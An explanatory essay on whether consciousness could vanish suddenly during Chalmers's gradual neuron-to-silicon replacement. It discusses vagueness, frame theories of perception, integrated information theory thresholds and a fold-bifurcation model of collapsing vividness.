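# Could consciousness vanish suddenly during neuron replacement, and can experience be vague?

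## What is the neuron replacement series, and what would a sudden loss of experience be?

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment about whether conscious experience needs a biological brain. A conscious person's neurons are replaced, one at a time, with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. If the resulting all-silicon brain has no experience, then experience must have disappeared somewhere between the first swap and the last. David Chalmers (1995) argued in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that the all-silicon brain would be conscious. He reasoned that experience could disappear only by fading over many swaps or by vanishing suddenly at a single one, and he found neither believable. He argued at length against fading and dismissed sudden disappearance in a paragraph.

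### Experience and functional organization

A creature is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience, and they call its felt qualities, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache, qualia. Being conscious in this sense is different from being awake, alert or sensible. Someone who wakes in a strange hotel room and cannot work out what day it is has muddled experiences, but is conscious without qualification.

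No instrument detects experience in this sense. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that even with a complete physical description of a mouse, it seems we would not know whether there is anything it is like to be one. This is largely why philosophers use imagined cases to study the question.

A system's functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Chalmers specifies one by listing a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's state depends on the previous states of all the parts and on outside inputs, along with the rules that determine the outputs. This specification leaves out what the parts are made of. A brain has many such organizations, depending on how finely it is divided. Dividing it into two hemispheres gives an organization of two parts, which is far too coarse to determine what the person will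 do next. The argument needs an organization fine enough to fix all the person's behavioural dispositions, meaning everything they would say or do in any circumstances. Single neurons are probably fine enough, and a coarser unit might also work.

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization at that fine grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping woman might count as an isomorph of her wide-awake twin, though the two are clearly not having the same experiences.

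Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences as that system. If he is right, neurons matter to experience only because of the causal pattern they form, and silicon in the same pattern would produce the same experiences. Many people find this hard to believe. Ned Block observed that the population of China could in principle organize itself to reproduce the pattern of a brain, and thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. John Searle made a similar objection about water pipes and wind machines. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Because intuitions on both sides leave the debate at a standstill, he offered the replacement series as a way to move it forward.

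The principle is also conditional. If the laws of nature permit an isomorph in some other material, then that isomorph has the same experiences. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen observes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that this is consistent with the view that only neurons and cells like them could ever reproduce a brain's organization. Showing that no chip could do everything a neuron does would therefore not refute the principle, but it would mean that the principle covers no silicon cases.

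### From Dave to Robot

The series starts with Dave, who is watching a basketball game. Fans are shouting around him, he can smell junk food, he has a throbbing headache, and the players' uniforms look bright red and yellow to him. Robot, at the other end, is a functional isomorph of Dave with chips in place of all the neurons. Robot receives the same inputs from the game and makes the same remarks about the uniforms. For the sake of argument, we can assume that there is nothing it is like to be Robot.

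A long series of intermediate systems lies between the two. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and effectors convert the result into the outputs the neuron would have sent. In *The Conscious Mind*, which describes the series in more detail, Chalmers (1995) allows the chip to work in any way, even by looking up outputs in a table, as long as each input leads to the output the neuron would have given. In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. They can exchange digital signals directly, so the signals between them no longer need converting. As chips replace more neurons, biochemical processes remain only outside the silicon and along its edge, and in the last system they are not essential. If glial cells, the brain's other main kind of cell, turn out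 to play a functional role, chips replace them as well.

Every system in the series shares Dave's organization and therefore his dispositions. Joe, a system near the middle, is part neuron and part chip. He cheers when Dave would cheer and complains of a headache when Dave would. Nobody can carry out such a replacement today, and Chalmers accepts that it may never be practical, but he sees no reason to think that the laws of nature forbid it.

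### The argument step by step

The argument is a reductio: it starts from the claim that Chalmers rejects and derives something hard to accept.

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave, has no experience.
2. Dave has rich experience. So somewhere along the series from Dave to Robot, experience disappears.
3. Either it gets dimmer and poorer over many systems before it runs out (fading qualia), or one system has rich experience and the very next has none (suddenly disappearing qualia).
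4. It is very implausible that one system has rich experience and the next has none.
5. It is very implausible that experience fades while organization and behaviour stay the same.
6. So it is very implausible that Robot has no experience.

Jeff Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a university course handout, reduces this argument to two premises, that if a Robot without experience is possible then so are fading qualia, and that fading qualia are not possible. The summary leaves out sudden loss, but the first premise depends on ruling it out. Someone who thinks experience could jump from rich to nothing in one step can agree with everything Chalmers wrote about fading and still believe that Robot feels nothing.

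Chalmers argues against fading by considering what it would be like to be Joe. If experience has half faded by the middle of the series, Joe sees tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and has a mild twinge instead of a headache. But he shares Dave's organization, so he raves about the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, and if belief is a matter of function, he believes what he says. Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone rational, attentive and undamaged could be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, with no way of finding out. People falling asleep also lose experience gradually, but they lose abilities along with it and do not think they are wide awake. Searle had imagined a patient who does notice, and who listens in horror as his own voice reports that he can see perfectly well. Chalmers answers that this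 horror would be a new mental state to which nothing in the unchanged organization corresponds. He adds that some blind patients deny that they are blind, but their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, while Joe's work as well as Dave's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe's introspection is plainly misfiring, and that calling him healthy because he functions like Dave assumes what is in question.

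The argument shows, at most, that Robot has some kind of experience. Chalmers uses a second argument, about "dancing qualia", to address whether red looks the same to Robot as it does to Dave. He imagines a switch that passes control back and forth between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate, so that the subject's experience flips between red and blue without the subject noticing. In 1995 he thought this was the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now favors the one about fading.

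Throughout, "possible" means possible given the laws of nature. Chalmers distinguishes this from logical possibility with the example of a plate released in a vacuum above a planet's surface. There is no contradiction in describing the plate as flying upward, but the laws of nature rule it out. He likewise grants that there is no contradiction in the idea of an unconscious Robot, and elsewhere in the book he uses the coherence of such cases to argue against the view that experience is just a functional state. His claim about the replacement series is that no law of our world would make Robot unconscious.

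Chalmers calls his reasoning a plausibility argument and does not claim to have proved his conclusion. He says an opponent can still maintain that Robot is unconscious if she accepts fading or sudden loss, though that position may be less plausible than she expected. Carrying out the operation would not refute her, because what Joe and Robot report depends on their organization, and they would report that nothing had changed whether or not experience had gone. The dispute therefore depends on how implausible each outcome is, and the plausibility of sudden loss depends a good deal on what exactly it would be.

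### Sudden along the series and sudden in time

The neuron replacement series is an ordered collection of systems. Experience vanishes suddenly along the series if two neighbours, alike except that one has a neuron where the other has a chip, differ so much that one has rich experience and the other has none. The phrase "blinks out" suggests an event, but this definition doesn't depend on time, and all the systems could exist at once.

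How fast experience disappears is separate from how it changes from one system in the series to the next. The two are easy to confuse because the series can also be described as a process that happens to one person. Chalmers describes it that way in his discussion of uploading, where replacing a single brain takes hours, months or years, so each system in the series is a stage in that brain's history. If surgeons replaced all of Dave's neurons within a tenth of a second, his experience might still pass through every degree of dimness in that time, which would be rapid fading. If they instead replaced one neuron a day, and Dave would have rich experience with a certain neuron in place but none with a chip there, the loss would be sudden along the series however many years the operation took. It would still be sudden along the series if his experience took a minute to drain away after that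 swap, as the new system settled down.

So the speed with which people lose consciousness when they faint or go under an anaesthetic is no evidence that a sudden loss could happen along the series. Brain function also changes a great deal in those cases, while the organization stays the same throughout the series.

A loss of experience is sudden when the drop from one system to the next is large. Suppose experience dwindles until one system has only the faintest glimmer of it and the next has none. There is then an exact step at which experience ends, but that step is only the end of a gradual fade, and Mogensen reads Chalmers as allowing, at least for the sake of argument, that a single neuron could make that much difference. Chalmers does not allow a large drop, whether in the brightness of experience or in its detail. If an intermediate system still had all of Dave's fine distinctions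 between shades of red and the next system had none of them, Chalmers would count that as a sudden loss too.

### Borderline cases

Fading and sudden loss cover all the possibilities only if every system in the series either has experience or lacks it. Many ordinary words do not divide things so sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* includes "heap" and "bald" among its standard examples. A million grains of wheat make a heap and one grain does not, but no single grain seems to make the difference. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, gets from one end to the other by steps that each seem harmless. For baldness, Varzi's *Vagueness* (2003) gives Picasso as a clear case and the Count of Monte Cristo as clearly not bald. Between them are people who are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, because neither the concept nor our use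 of the word fixes an exact number of hairs. These people are borderline cases, and a word or concept that has borderline cases is vague.

If "has experience" is vague too, there is a third possibility. The early systems would determinately have experience, the late ones would determinately lack it, and for some in between it would be neither determinately true nor determinately false that they have experience. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that such states exist, though his argument is not specifically about neuron replacement.

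A borderline case of experience is different from a dim experience. If Joe sees tepid pink, he determinately has experience, just as a man with thin, pale hair all over his head is determinately not bald. If Joe is a borderline case, we could not even say that he sees pink. In the version that Mogensen proposes, it is indeterminate whether Joe has exactly the same vivid experience as Dave, and determinate that he has no other experience. Joe is then not a conscious person who is mistaken about his own faded experiences. The series also need not contain a step from a system that determinately has vivid experience to one that determinately has none, because indeterminate cases lie between them.

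Philosophers disagree about whether experience can be unsettled in this way. Simon (2016) argues in *Vagueness and Zombies* that it can never be vague whether a given creature is conscious at a given time. If he is right, there is a definite answer about whether each system in the series, including Joe, is conscious, even if nobody could ever find it out.

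## Why does Chalmers reject a sudden loss, and would any threshold be arbitrary?

Chalmers gives four reasons to doubt that consciousness could vanish suddenly during neuron replacement. If swapping one neuron for a chip could end experience, swapping it back would restore it, so someone could switch a whole field of experience on and off at will. The laws of nature would have to contain an abrupt jump, unlike any law we know. Any threshold for that jump, whether 25 percent silicon, 50 percent or some other figure, looks arbitrary. And since we could divide the replacement of a neuron into smaller steps, a few molecules would make the difference between rich experience and none. He says that sudden loss cannot be disproved, but that it is very unlikely from the start.

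The size of the steps matters to all four complaints. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers considers Block's giant look-up table, an imagined machine that behaves like a person because it stores an output for every possible input pattern. A critic might build a series of systems from a person to the table and use Chalmers's reasoning to reach the absurd conclusion that the table is conscious. Chalmers answers that nobody has shown how to get there in small steps, and that a sudden loss is less implausible if neighbouring systems differ greatly. He objects to experience stopping when almost nothing else has changed. By his figure, each swap replaces one of the brain's hundred billion neurons with a chip that does exactly the same job.

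### Could experience blink on and off?

Suppose surgeons give Dave a switch that transfers one neuron's job to a chip and back, and his experience depends on that neuron. He flips the switch every minute during the basketball game. For one minute he sees bright uniforms and hears the crowd. For the next he has no experience at all, though he goes on cheering and complaining about his headache. Chalmers calls this implausible "if not entirely bizarre", but doesn't say why. His reason may be that Dave never notices, or that so small a change has so large an effect. He left this objection out of the corresponding paragraph in *The Conscious Mind*.

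If the objection to a sudden loss is that Dave never notices it, Mogensen replies that ordinary experience may come in discrete frames, like a film, with gaps in between. In that case, we all lose consciousness constantly without noticing, because we aren't conscious during the gaps. He contrasts this with Chalmers's dancing qualia, where the subject stays conscious while red turns to blue and so might be expected to notice. Mogensen claims only that discrete frames are a hypothesis worth taking seriously, and he cites a 2016 article by VanRullen and a 2020 article by Herzog and colleagues as evidence.

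Some of the evidence comes from brain rhythms. *The Rhythmic Embodied Perception Framework of breath, brain, and perception*, which favors VanRullen's view, describes an experiment in which people tried to detect very faint visual stimuli while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Whether they reported a stimulus correlated strongly with the phase of a seven-cycle-per-second rhythm about 200 milliseconds before the stimulus appeared. So the chance of seeing something seems to rise and fall with the rhythm. But this is evidence about which stimuli people detect, and their experience could be continuous even while their sensitivity to new stimuli goes up and down.

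Herzog's group studies a different phenomenon, the long stretch of unconscious processing that comes before a conscious perception. In *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024) showed people two streams of lines spreading out from the centre of a screen and asked them to attend to one. If several lines in the attended stream are offset, with one half shifted sideways, people involuntarily combine the offsets, even when the lines come up to 450 milliseconds apart. Other objects that appeared during the stream, such as a ring, did not interrupt this process. *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* reports a related finding. When a line with one offset appears for 30 milliseconds and a line with the opposite offset follows for another 30, people see a single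 line. A magnetic pulse to the brain as late as 360 milliseconds after the sequence starts can still change which offset dominates. The paper's results suggest that the length of these windows varies, even within one type of experiment, so the brain probably does not work at a fixed frame rate.

These experiments are good evidence that the brain can determine what someone sees well after the stimulus has gone, but weaker evidence for gaps in experience. The last thing a person saw might remain in experience until the next thing replaces it, so perception would update in steps without going blank.

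There is also evidence against one version of the frame hypothesis. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism Underlying Motion‐Position Illusions* examined illusions in which people misjudge where a moving object is. If the visual system samples at the pace of the alpha rhythm, a prominent rhythm in the resting brain, then the speed of a person's alpha rhythm should predict how strongly they experience the illusions. The researchers found no evidence that it does. The illusions also did not correlate with each other, though they should if the same sampling process caused them all. The researchers could not rule out sampling at some other frequency, sampling that differs from trial to trial, or correlations too small for their study to detect.

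Critics also dispute the interpretation of the older experiments. White has argued that perception updates continuously over a sliding window, and Fekete and colleagues have argued that the activity of neural populations is too slow and too continuous to produce discrete updates. *Conscious active inference II* replies to White that a later stimulus can prevent people from seeing an earlier one, an effect called masking, which is hard to explain if each stimulus enters experience as soon as its signal arrives. The paper is not a neutral source, because it defends a quantum theory of consciousness that is meant to explain discrete cycles. Masking does support a delay before experience, but again not a gap.

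So the frame hypothesis remains a serious possibility, and the case for discrete updating is stronger than the case for blank intervals. Even if there are gaps, they would last a fraction of a second and would presumably accompany some change in brain activity. Dave's gaps could last an hour, while his brain's functional organization stayed the same throughout. Mogensen's reply shows that a gap in experience need not be noticeable, but it doesn't make it more likely that a single chip could cause one.

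### Nobody left to be mistaken

Chalmers's main objection to fading is that Joe, halfway along the series, would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. That objection does not apply to a sudden loss, because every system before the critical swap has experience as vivid as Dave's and describes it correctly, while the systems after it have no experience. The later systems still talk about bright red uniforms, but Chalmers concedes that a system with no experience might reasonably be misguided in this way, since "there is nobody in there to be wrong".

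In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Nir Aides uses this concession to argue that the absurdity Chalmers finds in fading does not carry over to sudden loss. If Chalmers's separate reasons against sudden loss fail, Aides argues, the whole thought experiment is unconvincing. This seems right about the structure of the argument. Someone who thinks that Robot has no experience already accepts that a system can describe vivid experiences without having any. Sudden loss only adds more systems of this kind, whereas fading adds a new kind of error.

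The switch makes sudden loss harder to defend. Suppose the chip is in control for an hour, and then the neuron takes over again. Dave's organization is the same as if nobody had touched the switch, so he will say that he remembers the whole hour, including the noise, the junk food and his worsening headache. If his consciousness vanished while the chip was in control, he is now conscious and rational but mistaken about whether he experienced anything during that hour. Chalmers thinks a theory of consciousness may assume that people's memories of their experiences are not, by and large, radically incorrect, but Dave's memory of that hour would be.

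A defender can answer that the process that laid down Dave's memories ran in the same way whether or not experience went with it, so we should expect it to produce the same memories. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about Joe's reports in a 2024 blog post, *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. He imagines a deliberately simplified introspection module that finds out about experience by sending queries to other parts of the brain. If a silicon visual area returns the signals that a biological one would have returned, the module will report red whether or not there is any experience of red, so a mistaken report would be no surprise.

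This explanation is fair, but it only explains why the error would occur if experience could come and go while function stayed fixed, and the two sides disagree about whether it can. The defender can also limit the objection more simply by pointing out that the series itself contains no switching. Each system could have had its own mixture of neurons and chips from the start, with no lost hour to misremember. Sudden loss then keeps its advantage over fading, and Chalmers has to rely on the oddness of the jump.

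### How much can one neuron do?

Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that a sudden loss is implausible. He finds it philosophically odd that a tiny change would take someone from a wealth of experience to nothing. He also argues on empirical grounds that differences of a single neuron or less rarely have dramatic effects in the brain "unless they cascade into larger differences". He takes consciousness to be a property of large assemblies of neurons that can tolerate tiny changes.

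A single neuron could matter a great deal by starting a cascade, in which a change in its firing changes the firing of other neurons, and so on until much of the brain is in a different state. A swap in the replacement series can't start a cascade, because the chip sends its neighbours the same signals the neuron would have sent. If experience vanishes at a swap, it does so without any disturbance spreading through the brain.

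It is less clear how strongly the evidence from ordinary brains counts against a sudden loss. We know that people can get by after losing a neuron because they go on talking and acting as before. But everyone in the series does that, including Robot. Chalmers's opponent thinks that experience may depend on what the parts are made of as well as what they do, and she expects behaviour to survive any number of swaps. So evidence that function is robust shows that experience is robust only if experience goes along with function, which she has not granted. The evidence should still count a little with her, since it fits the idea that experience depends on widespread activity and makes it odd for one cell to be indispensable. But she could agree and say that the cell is indispensable only because so many others have already been replaced.

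A defender of sudden loss cannot escape the complaint about molecules by saying that experience fades while a single neuron is being converted. If it did, a finer series that converts the neuron bit by bit would contain systems with half-faded experience, each of them a Joe who thinks that his experience is vivid. Chalmers notes that this takes us back to fading. So the defender must say that the loss is sudden however finely we divide the steps, and that a change to a handful of molecules ends the sight of the uniforms, the noise of the crowd and the headache together.

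Chalmers finds a sudden loss hard to accept partly because of a general assumption he makes about theories of consciousness. He assumes that details such as the distribution of molecules within a neuron are unlikely to affect experience unless they affect how the neuron functions. Most people would probably agree about moving a few molecules around in a normal cell. But no replacement in the series affects how any neuron functions, so applying the assumption there comes close to assuming that the material cannot matter. Someone who holds that biochemistry matters will reject the assumption when it is applied to the series.

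Molecules in ordinary brains change constantly while the neurons go on working as before. In his discussion of dancing qualia, Chalmers says that if experience depends on such details, our colour experiences might be shifting all the time without our knowing. The same reasoning suggests that if changing a few molecules could end experience, ours might be vanishing now and then for no functional reason. An opponent can reply that only a change to a different kind of material matters, and that ordinary turnover replaces biological material with more of the same. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line there, and thinks the only principled place to draw it is at the level of function.

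### A jump in the laws

Chalmers's objection to brute discontinuities depends on what kind of laws would govern experience. He thinks experience is a basic feature of the world, like mass and charge, and basic laws connect it with physical processes. He expects these laws to be simple, and thinks a theory of consciousness should aim, as physics does, for laws short enough to fit on the front of a T-shirt. On this view, any jump in the connection between brains and experience would be part of a basic law or follow from one. In a note, he rejects the suggestion that the smooth equations of nonlinear dynamics could produce the jump without any discontinuity in the basic laws.

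Aides asks why a pattern in the laws of physics should tell us anything about experience, when Chalmers himself insists that physics alone gives us no reason to expect experience at all. If the laws linking brains to experience are a new kind of law, they might not be smooth like the laws we know. Chalmers's objection still has some force, because no experiment can separate the hypotheses he is weighing, and what other laws are like is one of the few things there are to go on. But it is a modest consideration, and it would be stronger if we knew even one law linking brains to experience.

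Someone who thinks that experience just *is* a kind of brain activity can avoid the problem. On her view, no basic law connects the two, just as none connects water with H2O. Experience ends where that kind of brain activity ends. The question is then whether there is an exact point at which a mixture of neurons and chips stops being a brain. Such a point would be strange, but not because of any oddity in the laws of nature.

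### What makes a threshold arbitrary?

A threshold might be arbitrary in the sense that nobody knows where it lies. A sudden loss in the series would certainly be arbitrary in this way, and its location would be hard to discover, because the systems on either side would say the same things about themselves. But our failure to find a threshold is poor evidence that there isn't one. Some philosophers hold that even "heap" has an exact cut-off that nobody could ever know.

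Another possibility is that nothing explains why the threshold is where it is. This matters less because all explanations end somewhere. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force, is about 1/137, and no accepted theory explains why it has that value. Chalmers accepts that the laws linking brains to experience would be like this. He writes that the ultimate laws of nature "will always at some point seem arbitrary", and that this makes them laws of nature rather than laws of logic. The exactness of a threshold is no special problem either. A law would need a percentage with about eleven digits to single out one swap in a hundred billion, and physicists have measured the fine-structure constant to about ten.

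The comparison with physical constants has limits. The same few constants appear in many different phenomena, so physicists can measure them in several ways and check the results against each other. A threshold for experience would have only one role, and nobody but the subject could tell whether it had been reached. If the fine-structure constant were slightly larger, atoms would be slightly different, but a small change makes an enormous difference if it crosses a threshold and none if it doesn't. So the comparison addresses why a threshold would fall at one value rather than another, but not why there should be a jump at all. Chalmers's paragraph raises both questions, and he needs the second, because the first could be asked about any constant in physics.

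Finally, a threshold might be arbitrary in the sense that there is no principled reason for experience to change at that point. Chalmers relies on this idea when he explains how we can choose between theories that fit all the data. On one such theory, only I am conscious. On another, people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. No observation refutes these theories, but we reject them because there is no reason why one person, or every other year, should be special. A law on which brains have experience if and only if they have at least 25 percent of their neurons would be arbitrary in a similar way.

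The percentages make sudden loss look a little more arbitrary than it is, though, because its defenders don't have to say that experience depends on a proportion. A theory could say that experience requires an unbroken loop of living neurons between two regions of the brain. Experience would then stop at the swap that breaks the last such loop. That might happen after 4 percent of the swaps if the surgeons began with those regions, or after 60 percent if they began elsewhere. Neither figure would appear in the theory or mean anything by itself. Both follow from the rule about loops, and it is the rule that has to be principled.

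Chalmers would ask why it should matter whether a loop is made of living neurons or of chips that do the same work. The question is fair, but it applies to every view on which Robot has no experience, including the view that experience fades. If there is no principled reason for silicon to make a difference, there is none for it to make a gradual difference. So part of the arbitrariness complaint is about the importance of neurons, and that part counts no more against sudden loss than against fading. Mogensen separately argues that even a sudden loss of vivid experience need not be arbitrary, using an analogy with handwriting that gets fainter down a page.

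Chalmers also applies the arbitrariness complaint to a scale of systems running from humans through mice, lizards, fish and slugs to thermostats. It seems odd to him that a system with some number of elements could lack experience when a system with one more element has it, and any particular starting point seems arbitrary. A theory on which experience has no starting point avoids the problem and "gains a certain simplicity". This is one of his reasons for suggesting that a thermostat might have some very simple experience, and perhaps that there is experience wherever there is causal interaction. He says he is much less confident of this than of his other views, and he allows that experience could begin at a particular point. But anyone who finds a conscious thermostat harder to believe in than an unexplained starting point has a reason to give the arbitrariness complaint less weight, and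 that reason ought to apply to the case of Dave and Robot too.

### Integrated information theory

A specific theory makes it easier to judge whether a threshold could be principled. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, though widely disputed, contains a rule on which a tiny change could switch off a system's experience. The theory uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far the parts of a system work as a single whole. Roughly, to find Φ, we first ask how much the system's present state constrains what it was doing a moment ago and what it will do next. Then we cut the system in two, treat the influence across the cut as random noise, and measure how much of that constraint is lost. We repeat this for every possible cut, and Φ is the smallest loss we find. If some cut loses nothing, Φ is zero, and the theory treats the system as two separate systems.

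A brain contains a huge number of overlapping systems that have some Φ, such as the whole cortex, the cortex minus one cell, or the left hemisphere alone. It would be strange if each of these had its own experience. In their 2015 paper *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply the theory's exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. A conscious system must therefore have a higher Φ than any of its parts and any larger system that includes it.

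Tononi and Koch give an example of how abruptly this could happen. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two hemispheres. Suppose these fibres gradually become less effective. The Φ of the whole brain falls, while each hemisphere keeps most of its own. Eventually, a minor change in the traffic between the hemispheres takes the Φ of the whole below the Φ of each half, and according to the theory, a single mind is then replaced by two. With made-up numbers, if each hemisphere has a Φ of 9 and the whole brain goes from 9.01 to 8.99, the whole brain goes from being conscious to having no experience of its own.

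This threshold is not arbitrary in the way that 25 percent is, because 9 is the point where one quantity overtakes another, under a rule that applies to every system. The rule is still partly unexplained, since the exclusion postulate is an assumption about what consciousness requires, and someone could reject it while accepting the rest of the theory. The threshold would also be unknown in practice, because the number of ways to cut a system grows so fast with its size that nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. So whether the threshold is arbitrary depends on whether the word means unprincipled, unexplained or impossible for us to locate.

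But the theory gives less support to sudden loss than this suggests. In the example, when the whole brain stops being conscious, two hemispheres with a Φ of 9 become conscious. The conscious system changes abruptly, but the highest Φ in the brain only falls from 9.01 to 9. As long as each small change to the brain makes only a small change to the Φ of each system in it, the highest value cannot plunge to zero in one step. Even if removing a single cell disconnected two halves of a network and took the Φ of the whole straight to zero, the halves would keep whatever Φ they had. The theory allows a rich experience to end abruptly, but some other system with about as much integration would then be conscious, whereas Chalmers's sudden loss leaves no consciousness behind.

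The theory's implications for silicon depend on how engineers build the chips. Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing, even if it behaved just as we do, because Φ depends on the causal links among the machine's physical parts and not on the program it runs. Robot's chips, however, physically influence each other in the same pattern that the neurons did. If we treat each chip as a single unit, Robot's Φ should match Dave's, and Robot should have the same experience as Dave, as Chalmers says.

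But integrated information theory does not let us assume that each chip is a single unit. The search for the highest Φ covers small scales as well as large ones, including the circuits inside the chips. If the circuits inside each chip were more integrated than the network that the chips form, the chips would have whatever experience there was, and Robot as a whole would have none. Chalmers requires only that the chips give the right outputs, but two chips that give the same outputs could differ in how integrated their circuits are. The theory does not rule out consciousness in silicon, but it conflicts with organizational invariance, because two systems with the same organization at the level of neurons could differ in their experience.

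Suppose, then, that the engineers use chips of the wrong sort, and Robot has no experience. Partway along the series, the mixture of neurons and chips might have less Φ than the remaining neurons alone. Dave's experience as a whole would end at that swap, and the remaining neurons would have a separate experience, perhaps without any sight of the game if the surgeons had started with the visual areas. As the surgeons went on, that group of neurons would shrink and its Φ would fall. This is much closer to fading than to blinking out, apart from the abrupt change in which system has the experience. Chalmers's complaint about Joe also applies again, since Joe would go on describing bright uniforms while the only experience left in his head contained no colours.

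## Can a continuous process make experience vanish abruptly?

Gradual causes can have abrupt effects. A column under a slowly increasing load stays straight until it suddenly buckles, and an animal population can dwindle for years and then collapse. If experience behaves the same way, replacing neurons with chips could end it at a single step even though every law involved is smooth. Chalmers considered and rejected this possibility in a footnote to his 1995 paper, but two philosophers have since built a mathematical model to show that he dismissed it too quickly.

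### Chalmers's footnote

Chalmers argues that nonlinearity is not enough to make experience vanish suddenly. In a nonlinear system, effects are not proportional to causes, so a tiny change in one quantity can produce a huge change in another, but the dependence is still continuous. If moving one quantity from 1.000 to 1.001 takes another from 100 down to 0, then some value between 1.000 and 1.001 takes it to 50. If the first quantity is the amount of living tissue in Dave's head and the second is the vividness of his experience, then some amount of tissue would give him half-faded experience, like Joe's.

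Chalmers adds that systems like these are usually sensitive because many gentler dependencies combine. In every fundamental law known to date, he says, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity". So a sudden loss of experience would require a discontinuity in the fundamental laws themselves.

Continuity doesn't quite guarantee that any system in the series has faded experience. The systems are separate points along a continuous curve, and the curve could fall from full experience to none while a single neuron was being replaced. Chalmers would respond by replacing the neuron in smaller pieces, but the pieces can't be smaller than atoms. Still, such a steep curve seems almost as much in need of explanation as a jump, which is the main problem for his opponent.

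### A model of collapsing vividness

Sebastián and Martínez (2024) offer one possible explanation in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. They accept that if continuous equations connect brains with experience, then what happens from moment to moment will be continuous too. But they think the moment-to-moment behaviour of a system is often the wrong thing to look at. Many systems soon settle into a state and stay there, and we mostly want to know which state that will be. A state is a stable fixed point if a system in that state stays there and returns to it after a small disturbance. Stable fixed points can change abruptly when some underlying quantity changes by an infinitesimal amount, and Sebastián and Martínez argue that Chalmers overlooks this.

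Their example, as Mogensen reports it, is an equation for H, a measure of how vivid a person's experience is:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

dH/dt is the rate at which vividness changes over time. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, but it can't be a plain count because the collapse happens at negative values. Suppose L is 0 for Dave and −1 for Robot, so that each of the hundred billion swaps lowers L by 10⁻¹¹. When L is negative, the LH term reduces vividness, and does so faster as L falls. The H³ term increases vividness, more strongly when vividness is already high, and the −H⁵ term stops it from growing without limit.

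Vividness stops changing when dH/dt is zero. This happens at H = 0, because every term contains H. To find the other resting values we divide by H, which leaves L + H² − H⁴ = 0. That is a quadratic equation in H², and its solutions are

H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2

With the plus sign, H is 1 at L = 0, about 0.94 at L = −0.1 and 0.85 at L = −0.2. The minus sign gives a lower resting value, 0.34 at L = −0.1 and 0.53 at L = −0.2. The two values meet at 0.71 when L is −0.25. Below that, the number under the square root is negative, so both disappear and only H = 0 remains. *Combinations of Bifurcations*, a set of course notes on the same equation, also places the change at L = −0.25.

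Vividness rises toward the upper value if it starts above the lower one, and falls to zero if it starts below. Suppose L is −0.2, so that the lower value is 0.53 and the upper value is 0.85. If H is 0.7, dH/dt is about +0.035 and vividness climbs to 0.85. If H is 0.4, dH/dt is about −0.026 and vividness falls to zero. The upper value and zero are both stable, so a person whose vividness is near 0.85 will stay near it, and a person who has no experience will continue to have none. The lower value is unstable.

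The collapse comes at exactly L = −0.25 because the two terms that do not involve L contribute H² − H⁴ per unit of vividness, which peaks at 0.25 when H is about 0.71. As long as L is no lower than −0.25, self-reinforcement can offset the drain at some level of vividness. After one more swap, the drain is stronger at every level. On the scale chosen here, the first quarter of the swaps would lower Dave's vividness from 1 to 0.71, and the next swap would eventually lower it to 0.

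This change is a type of bifurcation called a fold or saddle-node, in which a stable resting value meets an unstable one and both vanish. Numeric Jungle's *Dynamical Systems Lab 2* (2026), an online tutorial, uses folds to explain buckling beams, collapsing populations and voltage failures in power grids. Folds are common partly because they need no special symmetry. The equation itself contains no jump.

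### How long would the collapse take?

Mogensen points out that vividness in the model passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, and that the equation doesn't determine whether the fall would be fast or slow in any ordinary sense. The following values come from solving the equation for several systems that start with H at 0.71, at the edge of the fold, and differ only in L. Time is in the equation's own units.

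| L | H after 10 units | H after 100 units | H in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.2502 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0 |
| −0.2503 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| −0.251 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0 |

At any particular time, vividness depends continuously on L. After 100 units it drops steeply, but some systems still have a vividness of 0.66 or 0.20. Only the long-run value jumps. Chalmers is right that combining finitely many continuous steps can't produce a discontinuity, but the long-run value is a limit over unlimited time, and a limit of continuous functions can be discontinuous. For example, multiplying 1 by itself always gives 1, while multiplying 0.999 by itself gives about 0.99 after ten times and nearly zero after ten thousand.

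The longer we wait, the narrower the range of L that gives intermediate values of vividness. After about half a million units, that range is roughly as wide as the change in L from a single swap. From then on, nearly every system in the series has either a vividness of at least 0.71 or practically none. A smooth equation therefore produces the steep curve that Chalmers's opponent needs.

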